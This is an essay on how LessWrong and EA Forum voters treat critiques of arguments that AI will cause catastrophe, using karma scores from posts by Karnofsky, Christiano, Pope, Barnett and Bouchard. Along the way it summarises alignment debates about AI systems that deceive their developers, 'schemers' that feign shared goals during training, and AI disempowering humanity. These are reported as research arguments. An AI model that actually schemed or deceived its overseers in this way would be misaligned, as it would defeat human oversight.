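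Muehlhauser answered with a list of links to criticism that had done well, and other users accepted this as a refutation. The commenter replied that he had never claimed that readers rejected all dissent, only that they set some irrational limits on it. As an example, he cited a comment on politics that editors had not promoted although, he said, it had drawn almost 800 responses. Someone pointed out that editors couldn't promote comments, and that this one had only 32 replies, while the other 750 or so belonged to the post above it. He admitted the mistake but asked whether anyone would have been so harsh about it if they had agreed with him.

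One user, who often criticised popular positions such as the likelihood of an intelligence explosion, said readers usually upvoted him. He said most people who blamed downvotes on their opinions had argued badly or been rude. But he had also just seen two comments that he considered about equally rude and equally well argued, one at +10 and the other at −7. He took this as a sign that readers forgave rudeness more easily when they agreed with the rest of the comment.

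Neither side compared the scores of earlier critiques with Karnofsky's, but Karnofsky's post cites some earlier criticism. To illustrate his worry about proofs of safety, he quoted a LessWrong comment in which Wei Dai compared them to proofs in cryptography that later turned out to be wrong. He also found that Denis Bider and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had suggested something like tool AI in the comments under an old essay of Yudkowsky's, and that the discussion had ended unresolved. So at least two of his three objections had appeared on the site in some form, and by Muehlhauser's own account SI had not clearly answered them.

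Bider and Legg had written short comments, whereas Karnofsky had read most of Yudkowsky's essays, interviewed SI's representatives and spent years talking to its supporters. He turned the objections into a long argument that SI could answer point by point. A better text would have got a better response whoever wrote it, but an unknown user would have found it much harder to get those interviews.

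At least one earlier critique did get attention. In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose work SI had once funded, published an essay on why he didn't accept SI's "scary idea" that AGI would probably destroy humanity unless someone first proved it safe. The LessWrong discussion had 66 comments and was still growing when someone linked to it on Hacker News. But Goertzel was well known too, so this case does not show how readers treated obscure critics.

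Within three hours of Karnofsky's post, a user called Paul Crowley copied its sections into Discussion as separate posts. GreaterWrong gives their scores as 6 to 19 points, while the original scored 330. This is the nearest thing to a test of how readers would have treated the same text from an unknown author, but it is weak evidence because they knew these were copies and had probably already voted on the original.

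The evidence supports a weaker version of the complaint. Regular users knew the objections, but many other readers did not. One reader, who came to the site for psychology and philosophy, said he had often heard there that SI was a good place to donate. A well-known outsider then collected the objections and got an answer. The evidence does not show that voters had punished the people who raised the objections first.

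### Christiano on Yudkowsky's pessimism

Christiano was much more of an insider than Karnofsky. When Filan (2021) interviewed him, he was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center and had previously run OpenAI's language model alignment team. He also had an older connection with MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser what "Paul", apparently Christiano, was doing, and Muehlhauser said he was developing mathematical work from a MIRI workshop.

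On 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives many reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Christiano answered two weeks later with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", which opened with 19 points of agreement. He wrote that powerful AI systems have "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Paul Christiano's AI Alignment Research*. He added that dangerous systems could plausibly exist soon, that there might be no clear warning, that governments might respond uselessly, and that many alignment projects would not significantly reduce the risk.

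Christiano then listed more than 20 disagreements with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had argued that people must align the first really dangerous AI correctly on the first try, because failure would leave nobody to try again. Christiano replied that researchers can still learn a great deal from mistakes with weaker systems. He argued that some systems will probably try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would let researchers study deception while it is easy to catch.

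He also objected to stories in which the AI is far smarter than it would need to be to defeat humanity. He argued that slightly weaker systems would come first, so such an AI would not appear in a world like today's. People could use any of the weaker systems they had managed to align to help with alignment research. He therefore doubted that the world's only hope was a "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for a drastic step, taken with the help of an aligned AI, that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one.

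Christiano's other main complaint was that Yudkowsky was overconfident and moved too easily from saying that a method doesn't obviously solve alignment to saying that it is doomed. He argued that since any one of many methods might work, a pessimist has to explain why all of them will fail, including those nobody has thought of yet. He also thought Yudkowsky's arguments for a very sudden jump in AI abilities were too imprecise to justify his certainty.

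In the comments, Christiano estimated the chance of losing control of the future in this way at "more like 20% than 99.99%", and thought extinction somewhat less likely. One reader said that he would have guessed anywhere between 30% and 90%, and that he felt much better. Christiano's 20% is four times the median estimate in Grace's survey of AI researchers, so machine-learning researchers might well consider him a pessimist.

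Many people on LessWrong already agreed with Christiano. A user who reviewed the post for the Annual Review described Christiano and Yudkowsky as representatives of two camps, and placed most people in companies' AI safety groups in Christiano's. Another user, who had read two of their earlier debates, was confused about why the disagreement mattered, since both seemed to think AI companies should work a lot harder to avoid destroying the world. Christiano was certainly dissenting from the site's founder, but it is much less clear that he was dissenting from most of its active users.

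### Scores, the Review and Yudkowsky's response

Readers gave the reply almost as much karma as the post it answered. The table shows the highest-scoring posts of 2022 that disputed some part of the case for AI catastrophe or criticised Yudkowsky, with his own post for comparison. The scores come from GreaterWrong's list for that year, as of April 2025.

| Post | Author | Karma | Rank in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
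| AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities | Yudkowsky | 929 | 1 |
| Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer | Christiano | 898 | 2 |
| DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments | Krakovna | 395 | 15 |
| Reward is not the optimization target | Turner | 375 | 18 |
| Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case | Grace | 371 | 20 |
| Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records | Jotto999 | 338 | 27 |

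Christiano's post, which had 917 karma by March 2026, also ranked second on GreaterWrong's list of the highest-scoring posts of all time, again behind "AGI Ruin". It came third in LessWrong's *voting results for the 2022 review*, behind two posts by Yudkowsky, "AGI Ruin" and "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The latter had ranked only 25th by karma. Turner's post, which disputes a common assumption about the goals AI systems learn in training, rose from 18th by karma to fifth in the Review. Delayed voting therefore helped a very pessimistic post most, but it also helped a dissenting one.

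Yudkowsky's best-known comment on the reaction to "AGI Ruin" was a reply to a mathematics graduate student, who had written that he privately listed his disagreements with the post and that many of them matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" He wondered whether people were afraid to express disagreement until Christiano did, and said that if so, they needed to start talking. He thought something similar had happened on his own side, where the tone changed once he was the first to say openly that everybody was going to die.

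Several people told Yudkowsky that he was part of the cause. One wrote that when a respected leader publishes a long, angry post calling everyone else's attempts useless, people stop proposing anything for fear that he will think them stupid. Another said that people who disagreed with Yudkowsky, or with any other famous user, had to write much better comments to get a fair hearing.

### How much the authors' standing explains

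The reception of the two posts shows that LessWrong users will sometimes tolerate a direct attack on Yudkowsky or his organisation. Thousands of readers must have seen both critiques near the top of the site, and voters placed each in the top three of its year. But the critics' fame could have raised both scores, even if nobody was unfair to other critics.

A post's karma is the sum of its votes, so it depends on how many people read the post. If 10% of readers upvote a post and 2% downvote it, with one point per vote, the post earns 160 points from 2,000 readers but 8 from 100. A critique by an unfamiliar author could get one-twentieth as many readers as an equally good one by an established figure, and its low score would then push it off the frontpage before more people could find it.

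Christiano's own vote can explain little of his critique's score. With 28,163 karma in March 2026, he could cast a strong vote worth 10 points, about 1% of the total. Any advantage from his reputation must have come from readers being more likely to open the post or trust what it said.

The table offers some support for this explanation. Krakovna, Turner and Grace were all established on the site or in alignment research when they posted. Jotto999, who wrote the last post in the table, used a pseudonym and was much less well known than Christiano. He criticised Yudkowsky for hinting at forecasting skill without a checkable public record, and his post received slightly more karma than Karnofsky's. This is the best evidence here that a critic doesn't need to be famous. But readers could accept all of his criticism and still expect AI to be catastrophic, so his post's karma is weak evidence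 of how they would treat an unknown author who argued that it won't be.

The graduate student is the closest comparison to Christiano, since he had reached many of the same conclusions independently and had no reputation to help him. When Yudkowsky asked why he hadn't published them, he gave three reasons, in order of importance: turning his notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of work, he feared readers would dismiss him as a self-important newcomer with a shallow understanding of the field, and he expected someone more established to write a better rebuttal. Christiano did publish one, but the student's unpublished version has no score to compare with Christiano's 898.

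## Critiques by AI optimists since 2023

Unlike Karnofsky and Christiano, Quintin Pope was not an established figure and did not think AI very dangerous. When Filan interviewed him in June 2023, Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, applying language-processing techniques to biological data. He had become known mostly on LessWrong, for shard theory, an account of how people, and perhaps AI systems, acquire their values.

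In February 2023 Yudkowsky argued on the Bankless podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope answered on 21 March with *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a post of more than 9,000 words that goes through the interview claim by claim. He put the chance of doom at around 5%, which was about the median answer in Grace's survey of AI researchers but optimistic by LessWrong's standards.

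Pope cited the economist Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with surprising beliefs tend to develop their own vocabulary. Outsiders attack the beliefs as implausible without learning the vocabulary, and the insiders conclude that nobody engages with their arguments. Pope called himself an "alignment insider" and set out to engage with those arguments.

### What Pope argued

His most important objection concerns evolution. Yudkowsky often argues that evolution selected humans only for passing on their genes, yet produced people who care about other things, such as ice cream. He concludes that training an AI hard towards a goal doesn't give it that goal.

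Pope replied that the comparison matches up the wrong things. He divided learning systems into levels. A person's genome sets up the brain and determines what feels rewarding, much as training code sets up a neural network. What the person learns is stored in the connections between brain cells, just as a network's learning is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Evolution changes only the genome, so it cannot directly write values into anyone's brain, whereas training changes the weights themselves.

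On this account, people in prehistory and people today are two separately trained systems, not one system that behaved well in training and badly afterwards. Modern people like ice cream because eating it rewarded them. Pope's lesson for AI was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", though he admitted this is hard because developers often use learned reward functions they don't fully understand.

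One commenter asked whether Pope was proposing to use the correct reward function. Pope said he was only denying that ice cream illustrates the failure Yudkowsky had in mind. Another commenter thought Pope had made a mistake that undermined the whole post, because even if nobody ever rewards an AI for a bad action in training, the AI may later find a bad action that training never covered, just as people found ice cream.

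Pope's second objection was to Yudkowsky's picture of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner, so that a mind picked from somewhere in the sphere would almost certainly be alien to us. Pope answered that developers don't pick from the whole sphere, because they use learning methods that resemble the brain's, mostly prediction with a little reinforcement, and train on text that people wrote. As a sign that training explores a small part of what is possible, he cited an experiment that trained an image classifier by varying only 40 parameters out of nearly 30 million. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky could accept all this, since humans would still occupy a tiny corner if minds varied along 40 dimensions and humans were identical on 37 of them.

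The third objection was to the idea that alignment researchers should think like computer security experts. In security, attackers adapt, so a defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none. Pope thought that the training process is not an adversary, so a training method that works 99% of the time keeps working. The same commenter objected that a researcher must always ask what happens when the AI thinks about the method. The two agreed that the training process is not an adversary and that a misaligned AI would be one once it existed, but they still disagreed about how easily training would produce such an AI.

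The critique was substantial, and commenters discussed it seriously. Alex Turner went further than Pope. He quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 mockery of people who expected a neural network to become intelligent because it resembled the brain, and said that Yudkowsky's current arguments about AI values relied on similar reasoning. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky had mocked a bad inference and had not predicted that neural networks would fail. Turner edited his comment to make clearer which parts were his own interpretation, but kept the criticism.

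### Yudkowsky's reply and the quarrel about it

Yudkowsky's first comment began, "This is kinda long." He asked which part Pope considered strongest, so that he could test it as a sample if he found time. Like another commenter, he was puzzled that Pope had responded to a simplified podcast instead of Yudkowsky's more detailed writing.

A user called iceman wrote angrily that pessimists kept complaining that nobody engaged with their ideas, yet Yudkowsky was dismissing somebody who had done the work. He asked why anyone else would bother. Another reader, who had donated to MIRI and mostly agreed with Yudkowsky about AI for years, called Yudkowsky's reply "insanely disappointing" and said it was absurd for him, of all people, to complain about length.

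Others defended Yudkowsky. One pointed out that he had already debated his critics at length, including Christiano, Shah and Richard Ngo, and argued that asking for one point was better than ignoring the post. A critic answered that he would have preferred silence. When someone complained that the comment implied Yudkowsky's time was worth more than Pope's, someone replied that it probably was, since more people wanted Yudkowsky's time. Another commenter thought the people arguing had misunderstood Pope's purpose. In this commenter's view, Pope didn't need an answer from Yudkowsky, because he was addressing the same public that Yudkowsky had gone on a podcast to persuade.

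The comment had enough karma that one reader asked whether people were upvoting it only to make it visible. Someone suggested that LessWrong gives comments by high-karma users a head start, but that explains very little, because a comment starts with its author's normal vote, worth at most 2 points. Other people must have voted for it, either because they liked it or because they wanted everyone to see it.

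In a second comment, Yudkowsky suggested that Pope pick one item from "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" and respond to that. Pope had already done this in August 2022, in a post on item 16, which uses the evolution argument. He said that post had received less than 5% as many comments in seven months as the podcast reply received in a day. In April 2025, the older post had 81 karma and 15 comments, and the podcast reply had 359 karma and 233 comments.

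Yudkowsky's advice was reasonable in principle, but a critic who followed it got very little attention. A commenter who seemed from his wording to be on the site's team explained that people enjoy picking apart off-the-cuff remarks and that many long threads start with a misunderstanding. If he was right, the site's incentives pushed Pope towards the kind of critique that Yudkowsky then objected to.

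Pope answered the original question by naming his section on whether current AI improves itself as the strongest, since he was "pretty sure" Yudkowsky was wrong there, but he said he would be most interested in a response about evolution. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood his claim, which was only that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time somebody runs it. Pope said it hadn't occurred to him that anyone would compare a person's lifetime of learning with one run of a finished model. He thanked Yudkowsky, added the correction to his post and explained why he still disagreed.

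Yudkowsky had asked for a sample, and the one he got contained a misreading. That was a fair point against Pope, but it concerned the meaning of one remark and doesn't affect whether the evolution argument works. Yudkowsky's answer did not address that argument, although it was the one Pope cared about most and Yudkowsky often uses it himself.

### How Pope's critiques scored

Comparing Pope's critiques with his other writing removes some of the effect of an author's reputation. Pope's profile lists 17 posts besides questions and short notes. Four directly attack an argument for catastrophe:

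- the podcast reply, with 359 karma in April 2025;
- a post from April 2023 on the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment, with 206;
- "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (February 2024), written with Belrose, with 101;
- the August 2022 post on evolution, with 81.

All four scored above 67, the median of his other 13 posts. Several of those 13 were summaries of recent papers, which took less work than a long critique, and a reply to Yudkowsky attracts readers that a summary doesn't. The extra work and readers could hide a moderate penalty for optimism, but a severe penalty is hard to reconcile with these scores.

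Few readers can have known Pope's name when he posted "The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability" (December 2021), one of his earliest posts. It had 66 karma in April 2025, an ordinary, positive score, which is some evidence that a little-known optimist could be well received. However, the post argued for optimism about only one line of alignment research, a milder form of dissent than rejecting the case for doom, and some of the votes may have come after he was better known.

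"Counting arguments" probably fared worst among the clearly argued optimist posts. Some pessimists reason that an AI could be a schemer, which only pretends to share its developers' goals, in many more ways than it could share them sincerely, so training will probably produce a schemer. Pope and Belrose answered that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on anything new, since there are many more ways to do that too, but networks do not generally fail like this. The post drew 188 comments, nearly as many as the podcast reply, but had less than a third of its karma. It also scored below one of Pope's paper summaries, which had 120 karma and six comments.

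That gap might reflect downvotes from people who disliked the conclusion, the post's quality, or the lack of a famous person's podcast to respond to. Karma shows only the net result of the votes, so 101 could mean 101 points in favour and none against, or 250 in favour and 149 against. The post received 188 comments, so it was not hidden from readers.

In February 2023 Barnett criticised Yudkowsky about something other than AI, pointing out an error in his earlier book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Barnett's post had 366 karma in April 2025, 7 more than Pope's podcast reply. Two posts prove little, but readers gave a critique of Yudkowsky's case for doom about as much karma as a critique of his economics.

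### The 2023 Review

Optimists did less well when users voted on 2023's posts about a year later. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* gives these places for some of the posts about AI risk:

| Post | Author | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down | Yudkowsky | 6 |
| Alignment Implications of LLM Successes: a Debate in One Act | Davis | 15 |
| My views on "doom" | Christiano | 43 |
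| Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose | Byrnes | 55 |
| Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument | Barnett | 63 |
| My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" | Pope | 87 |
| Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn | Pope | 127 |

*Voting Results for the 2023 Review* reports that users wrote 6,264 posts that year and nominated 662, and that 209 received both a review and a positive vote total. Pope's reply therefore finished in the top 2% of that year's posts, but LessWrong features only the top 50, so it missed the list that future readers are most likely to see.

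Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who had commented on a draft of Pope's podcast reply, wrote the 55th-place post to rebut a later essay by Pope and Belrose. It ranked 32 places above Pope's best result. Pope's profile doesn't list the essay among his LessWrong posts, so some voters may have known it mainly through Byrnes's rebuttal.

Voters might have marked Pope down because they disagreed with him. But the Review is supposed to reward work that lasts, and a post that follows a podcast quotation by quotation is likely to date faster than a self-contained argument. Davis's post, a staged debate between an optimist and a pessimist, suggests that voters were willing to feature the optimists' arguments in another form. Davis had also been writing on the site for years.

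### The 2022 offer of a bet

An anonymous commenter complained that karma on LessWrong pushes people to conform, and that promoting worries about AI gets a user much further than dismissing them. He proposed hiding karma from everyone except moderators and encouraging anonymous posts. Another user cited as a counterexample a post that he said had more than three times the karma of anything else published that day.

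In April 2022 a user claimed there was more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of effective altruism to sound the alarm. On 9 April Barnett and Besiroglu called this strongly overstated in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven tasks, including unloading a dishwasher by robot and scoring over 90% on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. They offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that AI would manage no more than one of the seven by the start of 2026. They also offered a bet with a 2030 deadline, at three to one in their own favour.

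Comparing the offer with posts from the same day overstates its popularity, because 9 April 2022 was a Saturday and one day's posts are a small sample. In April 2025 the offer had 199 karma. Barnett's factual post about a new Google language model, from earlier the same week, had 108. The alarmed post that he and Besiroglu were answering had about 140 by the time they replied. The offer was popular by that week's standards, but Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post, which appeared at the start of April and all but gave up hope of survival, had much more karma, somewhere between 338 and 371.

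It is also a poor example of dissent about danger, because Barnett and Besiroglu disputed how soon powerful AI would arrive, and someone who expects it in 2060 can still expect it to kill everyone.

The moderators put the offer on the frontpage and left the alarm as a personal blogpost, so the dissenters reached more readers than the person they were criticising. One moderator said he had done this because he was excited about bets on AI timelines. Another admitted the combination was odd, but thought the alarm was mainly about what the community should do, whereas the offer made a plain factual claim. A commenter made the usual complaint about the frontpage rule, this time on behalf of the pessimists, saying that the decision had given the offer a karma boost and made it look better supported than it was.

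Critics also said the terms were unfair. Money is worth little to a person who expects to die before he can collect it, so a pessimist could refuse the bet and still be sincere. Some suggested paying the pessimist in advance and having him repay a larger sum if the world survived, as Yudkowsky had arranged with the economist Bryan Caplan.

Two people accepted anyway, one for each date. Barnett and Besiroglu staked $500 against $1,500 on the 2030 bet, which would make money on average if they won more than a quarter of the time. Barnett said he expected to lose that bet and still thought it worth making. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. Barnett later called the offer really bad in hindsight, and was surprised that more people hadn't taken it, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that the predictions were poor. He had relied on other people's descriptions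 of how hard the MATH problems were, and when he finally downloaded them he found many were simple.

### The critiques of 2025

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it drew new criticism. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a typical LessWrong defense of the book, Mowshowitz went through reviews and judged one critic's arguments "not new and well-answered" by the reasoning behind the book. He allowed that readers might not easily find those answers in the book itself, which is short and non-technical. He also praised the critic for making specific objections and for saying at the start that the risk was unacceptably high.

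A sceptic who bought the book and found a gap in it could fairly feel cheated to learn that the answer is in fifteen years of online essays. Regular users have heard the objection before and give it little credit, while the critic sees them defending a text by pointing to other texts. Pope had the same problem when he criticised the podcast.

On 25 November 2025 Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. By then the three ran Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI systems that could take over people's jobs. This gave them a financial interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make their criticism wrong. They opened by noting that their critics accused them of helping to destroy the world. They chose the book because they thought it came closest to a standard statement of the case for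 doom. They complained that it relied on parables and analogies, and that one chapter contained "effectively zero empirical research".

Someone who liked the essay copied it to the EA Forum, where a commenter objected to its demand for empirical evidence. The poster replied that he had neither written the essay nor read the book, but that, based on podcasts he had heard, he also wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to say more about evidence. It is unclear whether anyone posted the essay on LessWrong, or how voters there received it. That can't be inferred from its reception on the EA Forum, which has different readers and votes.

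### The cases side by side

The karma figures are from April 2025.

| Post | Author's standing | Claim | Karma | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concrete bet offer (2022) | Barnett and Besiroglu, AI forecasters | Dangerous AI within 3–7 years is less likely than claimed | 199 | 120 comments; two people took the bet; the author of the alarm retracted it |
| Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI (2022) | Pope, little known outside the site | Evolution says little about how AI values form | 81 | 15 comments |
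| My Objections (2023) | Pope, by then known for shard theory | Doom is about 5% likely, and Yudkowsky's arguments fail | 359 | 233 comments, divided; Yudkowsky answered one point |
| Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn (2023) | Pope | Human history doesn't show that abilities will outrun alignment | 206 | 65 comments |
| Counting arguments (2024) | Pope and Belrose, AI researchers | Counting possible schemers is no evidence of scheming | 101 | 188 comments |
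| Unfalsifiable stories of doom (2025) | Barnett and colleagues, company founders | The book offers stories and not evidence | Unclear | Argument on the EA Forum over whether the book needed data |

These examples are not a random sample. Pope's reply is in the table because people still bring it up when somebody says that nobody engages with Yudkowsky, and the bet is there because a defender of the site cited it as a success. Posts that people remember tend to have done well. Pope's other posts are less selected, since they come from a complete list of his work, but he kept writing and readers mostly liked him. A newcomer who left after their first optimistic post scored −5 would not appear in any such list.

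These examples show that LessWrong voters don't vote down every reasoned argument against AI doom, but they can't show how often voters vote down such arguments from writers with no following. All the named authors also wrote in a way the site rewards, quoting their opponents and giving probabilities.

### Upvotes and changed minds

Posts have no separate agreement vote, so upvotes from readers who agree with a critique and from readers who only appreciate it count toward the same karma score. The score therefore doesn't show how many readers the critique convinced. Under Pope's reply, one commenter wrote that he disagreed with much of it but was happy to see such a thorough response. Another wrote that he had strongly upvoted it and endorsed all of it.

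A few people did report changing their minds. The MIRI donor said the episode had slightly lowered his probability of doom, though he seems to have been reacting to Yudkowsky's reply at least as much as to Pope's arguments. One commenter who had argued for optimism in the thread later added a note saying he no longer held most of those views and had become somewhat more pessimistic. Pope made the most visible changes. He added Yudkowsky's correction, wrote a long new explanation of the evolution argument because the comments had persuaded him that the original was too brief, and admitted that he had overclaimed about whether people enjoy predicting what they see.

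Pope had less influence on the people he criticised. Two and a half years after his post, a reviewer on the EA Forum complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book still relied on evolution to show that AI would acquire strange goals, and mostly failed to address the differences between evolution and AI training. This was also Pope's central objection. Yudkowsky may have considered it and found it wrong, but answering it had not become a standard part of the case, even though Pope's post had received 359 karma.

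During the argument over the bet, the person who had raised the alarm retracted it, saying that it had not been constructive and that the offer to bet was a good example of constructive dialogue. They had changed their mind about how to argue, but not obviously about when AI would arrive. In June 2022 a Google model called Minerva solved just over half of the MATH problems, up from a previous best of about 7%, and Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%.

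## What people who feel downvoted for dissent report

Pope's critiques drew upvotes and he kept writing, but other dissenters say readers punished them for disagreeing. Their complaints have been much the same since at least 2012. They say that readers downvote opinions they reject, demand more of critics than of allies and rarely explain their votes, until the critics give up. Where the texts and their scores can be found, the complaints are usually partly right.

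### The 2012 search for better contrarians

On 18 April 2012 Wei Dai asked how LessWrong could get more and better contrarians. He knew a couple of people who sometimes had interesting ideas that went against the prevailing view, but who were, or seemed, too confident. Readers repeatedly downvoted both, and both left within months. He suspected there had been others, partly because so many old comments now appeared under the name "[deleted]". LessWrong's *Contrarianism* page, which collects posts on the subject, lists his question with 85 karma and 335 comments.

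Wei Dai thought readers drove away people who could have become good critics with some help, though he wasn't accusing them of rejecting valid criticism. He suggested offering advice on how to get a hearing, creating a separate section with looser norms, or allowing a grace period in which readers would overlook a newcomer's overconfidence. It also bothered him that readers valued his own criticisms so highly, since he was moving closer to the Singularity Institute and criticising less.

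Users disagreed about whether the site needed more contrarians. One expected them to lower the quality of discussion, and would rather have asked a trusted insider for the best counterarguments. Another defended contrarians by arguing that LessWrong's core essays make at least a hundred claims, and if each is 99% likely to be true, there is still a 63% chance that at least one is false. Later essays build on earlier ones, so a single mistake could spread, and an insider who accepts the essays is probably not the best person to find it.

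One user said the site was narrowing because readers downvoted questions outside a few favourite subjects, including some about physics. Another replied that he had downvoted two posts that seemed to fit this description and would defend doing so, and a third called both posts low-quality. The first user said he had meant a different post, and admitted he had forgotten that its score had since climbed back to zero. When someone else checked, the score was +1, and the same question had +2 on a physics site.

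One regular user remembered the downvotes but not that his score later recovered. The error is small in his case, but a newcomer who leaves after a bad first day will never find out that the score recovered.

Another suggestion was to relabel the vote buttons "more like this" and "less like this", because too many people voted according to whether they agreed. One user said this would discourage them from writing anything contrary. When they were downvoted, they told themselves their opinion was unpopular but possibly correct, and "less like this" would be harder to explain away. So some people believe readers are voting on their opinions partly because the alternative is more painful. They may still be right, but this is a reason not to take a writer's explanation of a low score at face value.

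Replies sometimes give a better clue to why a comment was downvoted. In one discussion of AI risk, a commenter wrote that the people worth deferring to were those with industry experience or academic qualifications. Readers downvoted the comment heavily. Another reader upvoted it and asked why it had been downvoted, and someone answered that people without such credentials can also say correct things about the risk. The person who answered was disputing the comment's claim, not how it was written, but may not have been one of the downvoters.

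### Yarrow Bouchard on the EA Forum

The most detailed recent complaint is about the EA Forum, a separate site with its own readers and moderators. It runs on software related to LessWrong's and has a similar system of weighted votes and agreement votes. Yarrow Bouchard writes there and on Substack, often to argue that human-level AI is not close. She says EA Forum readers have downvoted her for clearly correct statements, including standard definitions of machine-learning terms and her report of a survey flaw that the organisers later corrected. She says they have also downvoted claims she was quoting from leading researchers such as Andrej Karpathy, Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever.

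Her profile lists the karma of her 20 most recent posts as of October 2026. These are the ones that bear most directly on her complaint, along with her highest and lowest scores:

| Post | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem | 56 | 13 |
| A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey | 39 | 21 |
| Highlights from an interview with Sutskever | 21 | 2 |
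| Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype | 14 | 0 |
| Microsoft's CEO says he doesn't believe in AGI | 12 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind's CEO on what's still needed for AGI | 9 | 1 |
| AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling | 8 | 31 |
| EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0 | −7 | 20 |

Nineteen of the 20 posts have positive karma, and the median is 14.5. The four that report the views of well-known figures scored between 9 and 21, which is typical for her, but drew little discussion. The post in which she made her own case against scaling drew 31 comments and scored 8. The only post with a negative score appears from its title to be about the effective altruism movement, not AI.

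These scores don't support a strong version of her claim, but a modest version could still be true. Net totals can hide many downvotes, and the dispute over definitions took place in comments, for which she gave no score. Her claim was also comparative. She told a more popular user that he would earn much less karma per post if he opened a pseudonymous account and argued, as carefully as he normally did, that human-level AI was very unlikely soon. That would be a good experiment, though a laborious one. Bouchard's own scores can't replace it, because she has no equally careful posts arguing the opposite to compare them with.

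### The survey error

The survey came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks experts and others to predict the course of AI. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no option slower than "slow". On 14 November 2025 Bouchard objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot, including AI that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours.

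That same day, a reader noticed that the post was getting significant downvotes and asked the voters to explain why. The reader guessed that the voters disliked the phrase "major flaw", and thought people should be very reluctant to downvote someone who politely points out a real mistake. The user who had started the argument with Bouchard also asked others not to downvote her for a slightly abrasive style or for going against the consensus, and wrote that she had changed their mind quite a lot. The post ended with 39 karma, well above her median.

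The institute accepted two of Bouchard's points and rejected her first. A staff member soon agreed that the report should have said experts were choosing the scenario that *best matched* their expectations, but defended the scenarios themselves. On 20 November Bouchard also objected that the survey had asked people to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the report had presented their answers as the probability of each scenario.

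*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, showed that an expert's probability of rapid progress can differ a lot from the share of the panel they expect to describe progress as rapid. Some of the panel may describe progress as rapid even if it turns out to be slow. In titotal's example, an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely should answer about 35%. The institute corrected the wording but maintained that the mistake had no large effect on its findings. titotal agreed that it concerned only one of 18 questions, but thought that question was among the most important.

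Bouchard was right about the error, and readers did downvote her post. But they were downvoting it on the first day, six days before she added the technical objection. Their votes are better evidence of how they received her complaint about the scenarios, which the institute never conceded, and perhaps her tone.

Bouchard tried several times to persuade the institute of the technical error and failed. She then gave the argument to titotal, reasoning that titotal's reputation and mathematical skill would make it more convincing, and it worked. The explanation titotal gave was also longer and included worked examples, which may have mattered more than reputation. Still, the institute did not accept a correct objection from an unpopular critic until a more respected person made it. Votes had little effect, since the few researchers she needed to convince had read her comments.

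### A higher standard for critics

Bouchard also says that people who disagree with the majority have to be nicer to others than others are to them, and that even then somebody will tell them to be nicer still. Users made similar complaints in 2012. One said that whenever he defended a contrarian position on LessWrong, he got personal jibes and needless restatements of the consensus. He said he came to expect these and started out hostile, which made him argue worse, though he mostly blamed himself. If his account is right, readers could have judged his later comments fairly and still been partly responsible for their poor quality.

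People who complain of a double standard are usually describing other people's motives, but a few regulars in the 2012 thread described their own. One told Tim Tyler, a persistent critic of the Singularity Institute's predictions of doom, that it had taken him far too long to stop thinking of Tyler as a troll. Tyler had kept making the same criticisms without acknowledging the replies. The regular wrote that people who disagree with such a critic see a crank, while people who agree see someone doing the best anybody can against a more eloquent opponent. He changed his mind only after Tyler made a sharp comment about something unrelated.

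When Tyler asked which arguments he should have reconsidered, the regular said that Tyler tended to state opinions without arguing for them. Tyler replied that he had written a whole book on the subject. The regular also admitted that he found it hard to recognise good arguments for conclusions he disagreed with. This admission is stronger evidence than a complaint, because he gained nothing by making it. It comes from one man about one critic, but it describes how stance bias would look to a voter who did not mean to be unfair.

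Some time after agreement voting arrived in 2022, a LessWrong post made a much more general accusation, calling the site "an elaborate popularity contest". It claimed that votes favour whatever the majority already thinks and that readers upvote people with high karma for their reputation. But the post names no user, cites no score and gives no example of a good argument that did badly, so nobody could check the accusation. It also adds little to what Czynski had argued about weighted voting.

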